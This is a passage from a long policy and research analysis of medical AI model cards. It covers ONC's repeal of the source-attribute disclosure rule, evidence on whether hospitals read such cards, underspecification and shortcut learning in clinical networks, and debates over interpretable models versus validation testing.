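The California Department of Justice said its own findings contradicted ONC's claim. Healthcare providers had told its staff they needed clear and complete information from vendors. It also cited its 2022 inquiry, in which many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether bias persisted. These answers are good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but poor evidence that they read it once they had it. The inquiry began more than two years before the disclosure duty did, and hospitals that relied on vendors' assurances in 2022 might well have left the cards unread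 in 2025. The department also gives no example of a hospital using a source attribute.

ONC's second reason was that the expected benefits had not appeared. It had estimated those benefits for two uses of AI: predicting hospital admissions that good outpatient care could prevent, and detecting sepsis, the source of the $3 billion figure. By December 2025, ONC had found no published research showing that the disclosures had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. California objected that ONC offered no evidence of its own on this point, and said that ONC should improve the cards if some hospitals found them hard to use.

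California is right that ONC gave up early. Before a benefit could show up in research, a hospital would have to read an entry, replace or adjust its model and treat patients for a while, and someone would have to collect and publish the results. Eleven or twelve months is too short for most of that. However, the $3 billion was only a projection, so ONC had little more evidence for the benefits in 2024 than it had against them in 2025.

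The third reason is fairness between companies. The vendors called it "simply unacceptable" that ONC imposed strict requirements on certified software while many other technology companies selling health AI faced none. They were right that the duty was uneven, since it didn't cover companies that sold only standalone AI products. ONC said it lacked the legal power to set a single policy for both.

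California answered that certification is voluntary and valuable to the companies that have it, since hospitals treat it as a sign of trustworthiness. It accused ONC of following a "lowest common denominator" theory. Dropping the duty treats the two kinds of company alike, but it leaves hospitals with less information about the tools built into their own record systems. The vendors' grievance would be strongest if disclosure cost them money and never won them a customer, which again depends on whether buyers read the entries.

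ONC's last reason is that the burden slows innovation. Developers had told ONC that the requirements were costly and discouraged new products, but ONC cited no figure when it gave this reason. Its most concrete example of a burden concerned a different part of the same criterion. Certified software had to support predictive tools that used any item in a national list of standard patient data, including the type of a patient's phone number. ONC proposed to fix that by shortening the list. It could have shortened the list of source attributes too, for example by keeping the entries on the outcome, external validation and performance and dropping some others.

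California said ONC had considered only the developers' side. It argued that without the disclosures, hospitals would find it harder to comply with discrimination law and would be slower to adopt AI they had no reason to trust. This argument is as speculative as the developers' claim. A small company may find 31 entries expensive to write, or may find that a good result on outside patients is the best way to take business from a larger rival. Neither ONC nor California had data on products the rule had delayed or helped.

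For both the first and third reasons, ONC cites a single letter from the EHR Association, which represents companies that sell electronic health record software. These companies bore the cost of the rule, so they stood to gain from its repeal. They know their users well and could still be right. But the association sent the letter on 16 April 2025, only three and a half months after the duty began, when few hospitals could have formed a habit of using the entries.

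If nobody ever opened a source attribute, that would be an argument only against displaying them. ONC also proposed to remove the rule's separate duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, which didn't depend on anyone reading the attributes. The arguments for removing that duty are the uneven treatment of companies and the burden.

### Committees as readers

Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the source attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a blog about AI in medicine. Some argued that ONC was focusing on the wrong readers. A hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams read a card before the hospital switches a tool on. They can return to it later to check the tool's behaviour against the vendor's promises, even if the clinician who gets the alert never sees the card.

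If this is right, the share of staff who open a card is a very weak measure of its usefulness. Suppose a hospital has 4,000 clinicians and a six-person AI committee. If the committee reads every entry for every new tool and no clinician reads any, the source attributes inform every decision to adopt a tool, even though only about 0.15% of these people have used them.

The vendors' report about lack of time concerned clinical users during care, so it doesn't bear on committees. ONC's own remark was broader and included administrators. ONC had also encouraged people to judge the rule by whether clinicians used it. Its December 2024 guide described reviewing the entries as best practice for clinicians and urged them to tell their managers and software vendors, "show me the source attributes!" Patients might also read the entries. According to the guide, a patient who asks for their health records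 is generally entitled to the source attributes of a predictive tool that played a part in a decision about their care.

The argument about committees is plausible, because the health systems in CHAI's case study were already asking vendors for much the same information. But a committee can get that information by email without opening anything in its record software. The rule also gave access to users of the software, so a hospital comparing vendors before signing a contract might still have had to ask each one for its entries.

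Officials are also possible readers. The California Department of Justice says that, as a regulator, it values the transparency the rule provided, but it doesn't describe an investigation in which its staff used a source attribute.

### What the lack of public evidence shows

People outside a hospital are unlikely to learn whether its staff look up a predictive tool's source attributes in the record system unless the hospital or vendor publishes that information. Certified software had to let users give feedback on rules-based tools and export it with the user, date, location and action taken. According to ONC's guide, vendors and clinicians could agree to include whether the clinician had viewed or ignored the alert. The guide describes no such record of who looked up a predictive tool's source attributes.

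Vendors did have one routine way to report it. The certification programme requires them to test how customers use certified functions in practice and to publish the results each year. ASTP/ONC's *Real World Testing Condition and Maintenance of Certification Requirements Enforcement Discretion Notice* (ASTP/ONC was the office's name at the time) says that this requirement covers the group of criteria that includes the source attributes, but the notice also relaxed enforcement. Drummond Group's *ONC RWT Enforcement Discretion* dates the notice to 30 June 2025 and says that vendors still had to submit 2025 results for another group of criteria, on the interfaces through which programs exchange data. ONC had relaxed the main reporting requirement six months before it remarked on the lack of evidence.

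One vendor's report gives an idea of what such evidence might have looked like. eClinicalWorks sells record software to doctors' offices and other outpatient clinics. eClinicalWorks' *Real World Testing* (2026) gives monthly counts for 2025, which the company obtained by running queries on its customers' systems. These are some of the figures for January:

| Function | Uses in January 2025 |
|---|---|
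| New prescriptions sent electronically | 26,527,594 |
| Documents received about patients moving between providers | 897,285 |
| Health problems added to a record from an outside document | 304 |
| Full exports of one patient's record | 3 |
| Source attributes opened | No count |

The company doesn't explain why it left out decision support, but the reason may be that it submitted its testing plan in October 2024, before the disclosure duty began. Some caution is also needed with its figures, because it reports exactly the same number of new prescriptions for March, April, May and June. Still, a vendor that can count three exports in a month could probably count how often people open a source attribute. So the vendors who told ONC that users lacked time were well placed to measure use, but ONC cites no counts from them.

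The lack of public evidence that committees use the source attributes is only weak evidence that they don't. Suppose a person starts out thinking it equally likely that committees do and don't use them, and believes that use would have had a 20% chance of coming to public notice by December 2025. Seeing no evidence should then lower their estimate that committees use the attributes from 50% to about 44%. If vendors had been publishing counts, so that use had a 95% chance of coming to notice, the same lack of evidence would lower the estimate to about 5%. These percentages are invented, but the situation in 2025 was much closer to the first case.

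ONC can fairly reply that a regulator that makes companies spend money should be able to point to some benefit. Supporters of the rule had until the end of February 2026 to cite one hospital that had rejected a model because of its source attributes. California, which had been talking to hospitals about this kind of software, didn't cite one. This is some evidence that hospitals weren't using the entries heavily, but it would be stronger if ONC had first asked the certified vendors for their numbers.

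Evidence of heavy use might not have saved the rule. Elsewhere in the proposal, ONC does cite usage data, for a function that copies outside information into a patient's record. Customers of Epic, a large record vendor, used it to reconcile 66 million medications in 2024. ONC proposed to drop that requirement too, reasoning that vendors were unlikely to remove such a popular function. It also proposed to drop a requirement on care plans, partly because only 54 of 707 certified products supported it. These arguments are compatible, since a rule may be unnecessary for a popular function and unjustified for an unpopular one. But if both high and low use are reasons to drop a requirement, there are few levels of use at which ONC would have wanted to keep one.

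### The final rule of October 2026

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it removes 14 of the 60 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39. ONC therefore abandoned many of the removals it had proposed, but it went ahead with this one. The certification programme no longer requires vendors to display source attributes for predictive tools, manage those tools' risks, or keep reviewing and updating the attributes and risk management. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

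In the rule's opening pages, ONC writes about removing "burdensome and unnecessary requirements". It expects developers to have more time for what their customers need. It also expects lower barriers to certification to attract competitors and give healthcare providers more choice.

Most of the coverage, including Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports savings of about $1.5 billion. That is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, starting in 2027, discounted at 7% a year. It covers the whole rule, so it can't be read as the cost of the source attributes. Subtracting it from the $3 billion once expected from better sepsis care would also be unfair, because that estimate covered only this one policy over ten years.

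Nonalgorithmic also describes how ONC answered its critics. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but kept to the repeal, arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. If that summary is complete, the first argument doesn't address the objection that committees read the cards so that clinicians don't have to. That argument also goes further than the December proposal, in which ONC said only that it had no public evidence of use.

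The appeal to the FDA wasn't among the four reasons in the proposal. Many of the decision-support tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so a hospital can't assume that a federal agency has looked at its sepsis model. The appeal would be a strong argument if the FDA did review these tools.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, said on the day of the release that it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations and had not gone ahead with some proposals that worried it. Its statement doesn't mention model cards.

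Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. This should be fairly easy for vendors at first, because they have already written the entries for the tools they supplied under the rule. Hospitals can also ask for things the rule never guaranteed, such as a trial on their own patients before they pay. But hospitals differ in bargaining power. Under the rule, a rural hospital was entitled to the same entries as Kaiser Permanente. Now it will have to negotiate for them with a vendor it may not be able to replace.

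Monitoring becomes the hospital's job too, unless the contract says otherwise. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording the alerts that staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't (22 of every 38). A card written before the pilot couldn't have contained this figure. It became public because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them.

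### Studies of readers

There is very little direct evidence on who reads model cards and what they do next. In their arguments over the source attributes, neither ONC nor California cites a study in which researchers watched hospital staff use them. The existing research is mostly from outside medicine and covers narrower questions.

*What's documented in AI?*, the analysis of some 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, also tested whether cards affect people's choices. The researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate correlation between adding a card and a rise in weekly downloads. This suggests that a card can make a model more attractive to developers, but it doesn't show that they read the card closely, since a long page may also be easier to find in a search or look more professional. Downloading a model is also free, so the result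 may not apply to a hospital, which commits money and patients when it adopts one.

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan and colleagues (2022) studied whether readers understand model cards. They were concerned that more and more analysts with no training in machine learning were using language models whose documentation assumed such training. They designed cards that let readers explore the results and try the model, and interviewed 30 people, who thought aloud as they used ordinary or interactive cards. Some were experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, whose comments informed the design, and the rest were non-expert analysts who used models in their jobs.

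The interviews suggested that interaction, plain wording, visual cues and prominent warnings can help non-experts make sense of a model. Vendors could supply the source attributes as 31 written entries with nothing interactive, but a hospital committee might learn more from entering data for a few typical patients and watching the sepsis score change than from reading an AUROC.

But 30 interviews can't establish how often readers misunderstand a card, and the models in the study processed text for analysts, not records for doctors. The study is also from 2022, and readers today could ask a chatbot to explain an entry, which might help them or give them false confidence. Most importantly, the researchers gave every participant a card, so the interviews can't settle ONC's doubt about whether busy people would open one at all.

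Researchers could easily design a better test. They could give purchasing committees the cards of two sepsis models, one of which had never been tested on outside patients, and see whether the committees noticed and chose the other. For comparison, other committees could choose using the vendors' ordinary sales material. Vendors could also count how often staff in each role open the entries. Sendak and colleagues asked for rigorous testing of their label in 2020, before the idea became a federal requirement. When ONC decided to repeal that requirement six years later, the evidence in the debate was still largely what vendors and hospitals had told officials.

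## The case that a card cannot state what a network learned

Suppose a hospital committee reads every entry on a card, and the developer has filled them all in honestly. Some critics would say that the committee still lacks the most important fact about the network, which is what it learned from its data. Their argument has three steps:

1. A card records what went into training (the data, the labels, the type of model) and how the finished network scored on certain tests.
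2. Many different functions, meaning ways of turning an input into an output, fit the same record.
3. So the record doesn't tell a reader which of these functions the network computes.

Step 2 is true of any finite set of tests, so it isn't very worrying by itself. If two networks differ only on images that no hospital will ever take, the difference doesn't matter in practice. The argument matters only if training produces networks that get the same scores but behave differently on patients a hospital is likely to see.

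### Two networks with the same card

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of which show pneumonia. One of its scanners prints a small mark in the corner of each image, and staff mostly use that scanner for very ill patients. The mark therefore appears on 90% of the images with pneumonia (180 of 200) and 10% of the healthy ones (80 of 800).

Network A relies on signs of disease in the lungs and has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Network B flags every image that has the mark, regardless of what the lungs look like. A second hospital, with the same share of ill patients, buys both networks. Its scanners print the mark on half of all images, whether or not the patient is ill.

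| | A, first hospital | B, first hospital | A, second hospital | B, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 69% | 69% | 69% | 20% |

At the first hospital, the two networks have identical results. The rest of their cards could match too, including the training data, the type of model and the intended use. The results by age and sex would also match if the mark were equally common in each group. At the second hospital, B does no better than a coin toss. Its sensitivity and specificity fall to 50%, and 20% of the patients it flags are ill, the same share as among all patients.

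Real networks are more likely to mix the two features. Suppose errors from the lung signs and the mark are independent. A network that flags only images with both would classify 95% of the first hospital's images correctly, compared with 90% for A or B, so training would favour the mixture. At the second hospital it would catch only 90 of the 200 ill patients, fewer than B. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports a similar result for a chest X-ray network. The network's AUROC was 0.985 on data containing a misleading correlation, 0.805 when researchers balanced the data, and 0.458 when they reversed the correlation.

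### Splitting the results by the mark

Supporters of cards can fairly reply that disaggregated evaluation would expose B at once, even using only the first hospital's images. Of the 20 ill patients whose images lack the mark, A would catch about 18 and B would catch none. Of the 80 healthy patients whose images have it, A would wrongly flag about 8 and B would flag all 80. Nobody would have to examine the weights. The factors section that Mitchell and colleagues proposed already covers instruments such as scanners.

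*DDxBasis* (2026) used this kind of split on a real network, dividing chest X-rays by view position, the direction from which the beam passes through the patient. The classifier's AUROC was 0.225 higher on X-rays whose view position predicted the right answer than on those where it predicted the wrong one. But an earlier step in the analysis had already flagged view position as a possible shortcut, so the researchers had a reason to check it.

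A developer who doesn't suspect the scanner mark won't split the results by it. Testing every possible split isn't a realistic alternative. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as sex, over or under 65, and mark or no mark, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subgroups. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

diseased cases in each subgroup. That comes to about 142,000 diseased cases, or more than 700,000 X-rays if a fifth of them show pneumonia, and real patients would not divide evenly among the subgroups.

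This calculation somewhat overstates the difficulty. A developer can take the factors one at a time, which gives only 20 groups, and each patient counts towards ten of them. If each factor split the patients evenly, 278 diseased cases would be enough. Finding a large failure also takes far fewer cases than measuring a rate precisely, and B's failure to catch any of the 20 unmarked cases would be obvious. The developer needs the large numbers to find failures confined to a combination of factors, such as older women whose images carry the mark.

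The list of factors is the more serious limit. Some shortcuts are obvious once someone has pointed them out. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a typical one, the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Others may be faint differences in image processing that no radiologist has noticed and no hospital records. A card could help by describing the training data in enough detail for readers to suspect a shortcut, such as the share of diseased and healthy images from each scanner. But a developer who noticed that imbalance would probably crop out the mark before training.

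### Networks that differ only in the random seed

The example of A and B shows that two networks could have the same card and different shortcuts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether this happens in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on data from other sources.

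They first illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the growth rate of cases depends on how fast people infect each other and how long they stay infectious. Suppose patients with one disease each infect 0.3 people a day for ten days, and patients with another each infect 0.7 people a day for two days. Both diseases initially grow at the same rate, because 0.3 − 1/10 and 0.7 − 1/2 both equal 0.2. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population would have the first disease, compared with about 5% for the second. The early case counts fit both, so the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure starts.

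D'Amour and colleagues repeated the same neural network training many times, usually changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They checked that the resulting networks scored about the same on an ordinary test, then compared them on stress tests, each of which probes a particular kind of behaviour.

| Task | Networks | Ordinary test | Stress test |
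|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | 50 | 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation of the network's gender associations with the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Predicting kidney injury from hospital records | 15 | 34.6 to 36.6 on a 100-point measure | Times of day shifted and some blood tests removed: lower scores, more widely spread |
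| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 10 | Similar AUROCs | Images from an unfamiliar type of camera: AUROCs more widely spread |

The 100 pronoun networks would have looked interchangeable on a card, even though some networks' answers were about twice as strongly linked to job stereotypes as others'. A network's accuracy barely predicted how strong that link was.

The kidney networks are the example closest to the scanner mark. Doctors order blood tests at certain times and in certain combinations, partly because of ward routine and partly because they are worried about a patient. A network can therefore use both the pattern of orders and the patient's blood to predict kidney injury. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the times and removed the less relevant tests, then compared two networks that differed only in their seed. One changed its risk estimates far more than the other, and most of the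 decisions that flipped did so in only one of the two. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so relying on that input was unnecessary, and the ordinary score couldn't show which networks relied on it.

The results from medical images are weaker. For the eye networks, the test on the unfamiliar camera used only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but chance alone would produce a difference in spread that large only about 1% of the time. Two of the networks also gave similarly reliable risk estimates on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. In a similar experiment with ten networks that classify skin conditions, accuracy varied more for some skin types than for the test set as a whole. Only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03),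 and with four tests, chance alone would produce at least one result like that about 11% of the time. Another skin type had only 109 images, too few for a reliable estimate.

Together, the experiments are good evidence for the second step of the critics' argument. Ordinary training does produce networks that have matching scores but behave differently, and the differences can matter to a hospital with different cameras or ward routines. The experiments are also evidence for the supporters' reply, since a well-chosen test revealed the difference every time. D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing stress tests for each application, but add that a result from such a test applies only to the trained network that was tested. If a vendor retrains its model with the same data and a new seed, the results on the old card may no longer hold.

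Retraining with new seeds, however, might not reveal that a network relies on the scanner mark. The mark improves the score at the first hospital, so every network trained there would tend to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, where a network that relied on better features could score just as well.

### Later experiments

Others had noticed the problem before D'Amour and colleagues. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces it back to at least 1989. Since 2025, researchers have measured it on a larger scale.

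For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on five kinds of medical image, with 50 for each combination of image type and network design. Within each group of 50, only the starting weights of the last layer differed. By their main statistical test, all but two of the 1,000 networks were indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. But at least two of the 50 gave conflicting answers for some patients, from 1.2% of them for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. For those patients, the diagnosis depends on which network the developer happened to release.

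The 50% figure needs some caution because the breast ultrasound test set had only 156 images, too few for the first test to distinguish a network with 83% accuracy from one with 93%. A second test, which compared networks image by image, found many more differences. Still, a card reporting accuracy on 156 images would give readers no better way to choose between networks.

Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several networks on each image and sending the image to a doctor when the networks' answers differ. This made the results more consistent, and larger networks also helped when they were more accurate. But on chest X-rays, the networks sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. If every network had learned to rely on a scanner mark, their answers would match then too.

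Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and compared those with similar accuracy. For up to about half the images in a standard set of small photographs, at least two networks in a pool gave different answers. Any one pair would disagree less often, since two networks that are each right 86% of the time can disagree on at most 28% of images. Networks can also agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the input.

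Apicella and colleagues then looked at cases where two networks gave the same answer, and used four methods to estimate which inputs had influenced each network most. The lists of influential inputs often differed, especially when the networks had learned from tables of numbers and started with different weights. This is direct but inconclusive evidence about what the networks learned. Apicella and colleagues warn that differing lists don't prove the networks work differently, and the four methods can disagree even about a single network.

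The clearest evidence of differences inside networks comes from an artificial task. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final training errors were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then trained each model to work out angles between lines joining cities, using examples that never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. Most models did well on new examples of the same kind, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on examples that mixed the two regions.

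Yang and Park then trained two of the poor models to imitate one of the best. The two models still did badly on mixed examples after copying the good model's outputs, but their accuracy rose to 28% and 27% when they instead copied its internal representation of the cities, the numbers that the fifth of its six layers produced for each city. A card records outputs, and here the outputs on ordinary text didn't carry the information the models needed for mixed examples. However, these were tiny models in an invented world, and the new task exposed the differences between them. A hospital that uses a network exactly as sold, on patients like those in the test, may never encounter such differences.

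Other evidence suggests that training is more predictable than these results imply. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found that 50 training runs of language models in five sizes were highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds drifted apart and then slowly became more alike in their predictions, while smaller ones never did. Underspecification may therefore shrink as models grow. But both papers studied language models, and D'Amour and colleagues found large differences between image networks that had first trained on 300 million photographs. Similar predictions on ordinary text also don't guarantee similar internals, as Yang and Park's experiment shows.

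Seeds also matter when comparing products. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons between medical imaging methods. When scores varied by about one percentage point from seed to seed, a one-point lead was poor evidence that one method was better, however large the test set. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* reports that, on brain scans from Africa, changing the seed of one component made as much difference to outlining the core of a tumour as switching between two rival systems. For outlining the whole tumour, it made much less difference than switching did. A hospital buying one finished network can mostly ignore this variation until the vendor sends an update, because it receives the same network that the developer tested.

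### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions with serious consequences should use models that people can read, instead of networks with explanations added afterwards. If such an explanation matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. If it matches the network in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

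Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin and colleagues developed a program that searches for the best short list of rules, and on data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this model:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
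- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. A model card could print them in full, and every reader would know exactly what the model had learned. The critics' argument therefore applies only to models too complicated to print, which Rudin recommends avoiding where possible. But COMPAS isn't a neural network, so the example shows only that a short list of rules can be about as accurate as a secret formula. A readable model can also be unfair. A three-line rule for predicting health costs could disadvantage Black patients as badly as the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

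Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, despite the common assumption that they are, when the data consist of meaningful items such as age, blood pressure or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing methods did.

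Rudin also uses the Rashomon effect to argue for simple models. If a great many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. On this view, the existence of so many models, which prevents a card from identifying what a network learned, is also a reason to expect that a readable substitute exists. This is plausible for tables of data, but Rudin presents it as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

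One of Rudin's policy proposals would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The developer would have to build a readable model to get that figure, which would fit on one line of a model card. A hospital could then see how much accuracy it would give up by choosing the readable model.

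The main objection concerns images and text. A doctor can make sense of a rule about age, but not one about the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains in accuracy on images, and that a readable model is much harder to define for them. Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers to examples of each and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones Rudin's colleagues built them from.

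Such a design could have exposed network B, because a picture of the scanner mark would have appeared among its stored examples. But the similarity scores still come from a trained network, so a radiologist would see which two patches of lung it had matched but not why it scored them as similar. Success with birds also doesn't show that the method would perform as well as the best networks on X-rays. The gap is wider for text, since no readable set of rules can draft a clinical note nearly as well as a language model.

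Whether a readable model is worth some loss of accuracy depends on how likely a hidden failure is. Suppose a readable model catches 85% of pneumonia cases at any hospital. Of 200 ill patients at the second hospital, it would miss 30, while network A would miss 20 and network B would miss 100. A buyer who had only the card, and cared only about missed cases, should choose the readable model if the chance of getting B was more than one in eight. But the second hospital could test the network on its own X-rays before buying. With just 40 ill patients, A should catch about 36 and B about 20.

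## The case for relying on tests instead of explanations

A hospital that tests network B on 40 of its own ill patients can reject it without knowing about the scanner mark. Some people argue more generally that clinicians need proof that a medical AI tool works but don't need an explanation of how it works, and that such an explanation may even mislead them.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

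The philosopher Alex John London set out this position in 2019. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will carry a given load because they have accurate models of the materials and forces involved. London argues that medicine rarely has knowledge of that kind, although people often expect medical experts to justify their decisions the way engineers do. London's examples include lithium and aspirin. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they kept using both drugs because patients got better.

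London also describes plausible theories that harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Doctors also relied on a false theory about how drugs act when they treated late-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. In another trial, researchers tried to protect people at high risk of lung cancer by giving them large doses of beta-carotene and retinol. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group.

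These cases are good evidence that a theory can't replace a trial, but weaker evidence that explanations add nothing after a trial. London also chose cases in which the theory failed. Theory succeeded with insulin, which researchers found because they had correctly reasoned that people with diabetes lacked something the pancreas produces.

London adds that doctors are opaque too. They adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses using associations they often couldn't explain, and two equally qualified doctors may disagree. A program's error rate is at least easy to measure. A less accurate model also misses patients whom a better one would catch. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show a benefit that makes up for those missed patients.

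London's position is largely compatible with Rudin's. Rudin's proposed ban applies only where a readable model is equally accurate, and London objects to giving up accuracy. They mainly disagree about how often a hospital would have to choose between a readable model and a more accurate one.

The pneumonia model also rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and researchers who studied the problem preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London's unusual reading is that the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, which for people with asthma meant intensive care. It was wrong only as a prediction of who would die without that care. The remedy is to use a model only for the decisions someone has tested it on.

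This account of the model's error is fair, but it understates the benefit of a readable model. If the model had allocated intensive care beds in a trial, the deaths of patients with asthma would have exposed the problem. A developer who could see that asthma lowered the risk score might have called off the trial.

### Where a model looked and what it saw

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient and may give clinicians false confidence. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both on patients like those in the training data and on patients from elsewhere.

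Their main objection is that a method can indicate which part of an image a model relied on without showing what the model detected there. A saliency map for an X-ray of a collapsed lung, for example, might have a bright patch over the upper right side of the chest. The network may have responded to the edge of the lung, which is the sign a radiologist would look for, or it may have used a shortcut, the chest drain that passes through the same area. The map would look the same in both cases. A radiologist who sees the lung's edge under the bright patch will naturally assume that the network used it too.

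Saliency maps still have some use. Network B's map would be bright at the scanner mark, and a developer who saw this on image after image would know something was wrong. But a doctor with one patient learns very little from a bright patch in a sensible place. The location may also be wrong. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that seven widely used methods did worse than human experts at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays.

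Babic and colleagues make a similar case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They criticize post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the network has given its output. Because the opaque network still makes the decision, the explanation can sound sensible but have little to do with that decision. They call what the user gains "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. Rudin makes a similar criticism but concludes that hospitals should replace the network, whereas Babic and colleagues would keep it and not require an explanation.

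### What counts as proof

London wants developers to name the specific decisions for which they have evidence and to discourage other likely uses. They should find the conditions under which the model stops being accurate and test it on several datasets from different settings. Before routine use, they should compare it with current care in a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start and measures outcomes that matter to them, such as survival. They should keep checking the model after launch.

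A model card could report all of this testing, but writing one doesn't ensure that anyone does the tests. The label on a prescription drug summarises years of trials that the manufacturer had to run, whereas the federal disclosure rule let developers answer "unknown" about outside tests. By London's standard, a tool without such a test shouldn't guide decisions until someone has run one. Someone who agrees might therefore care less than California did about the repeal of the source attributes, and more about whether anyone will require trials.

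### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A recent result shows how much a test can establish without an explanation. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in steps. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how an "orchestrator" coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. The system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if needed, revising its working diagnosis as it goes.

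An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. In each one, the system or doctor chooses the questions and tests, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

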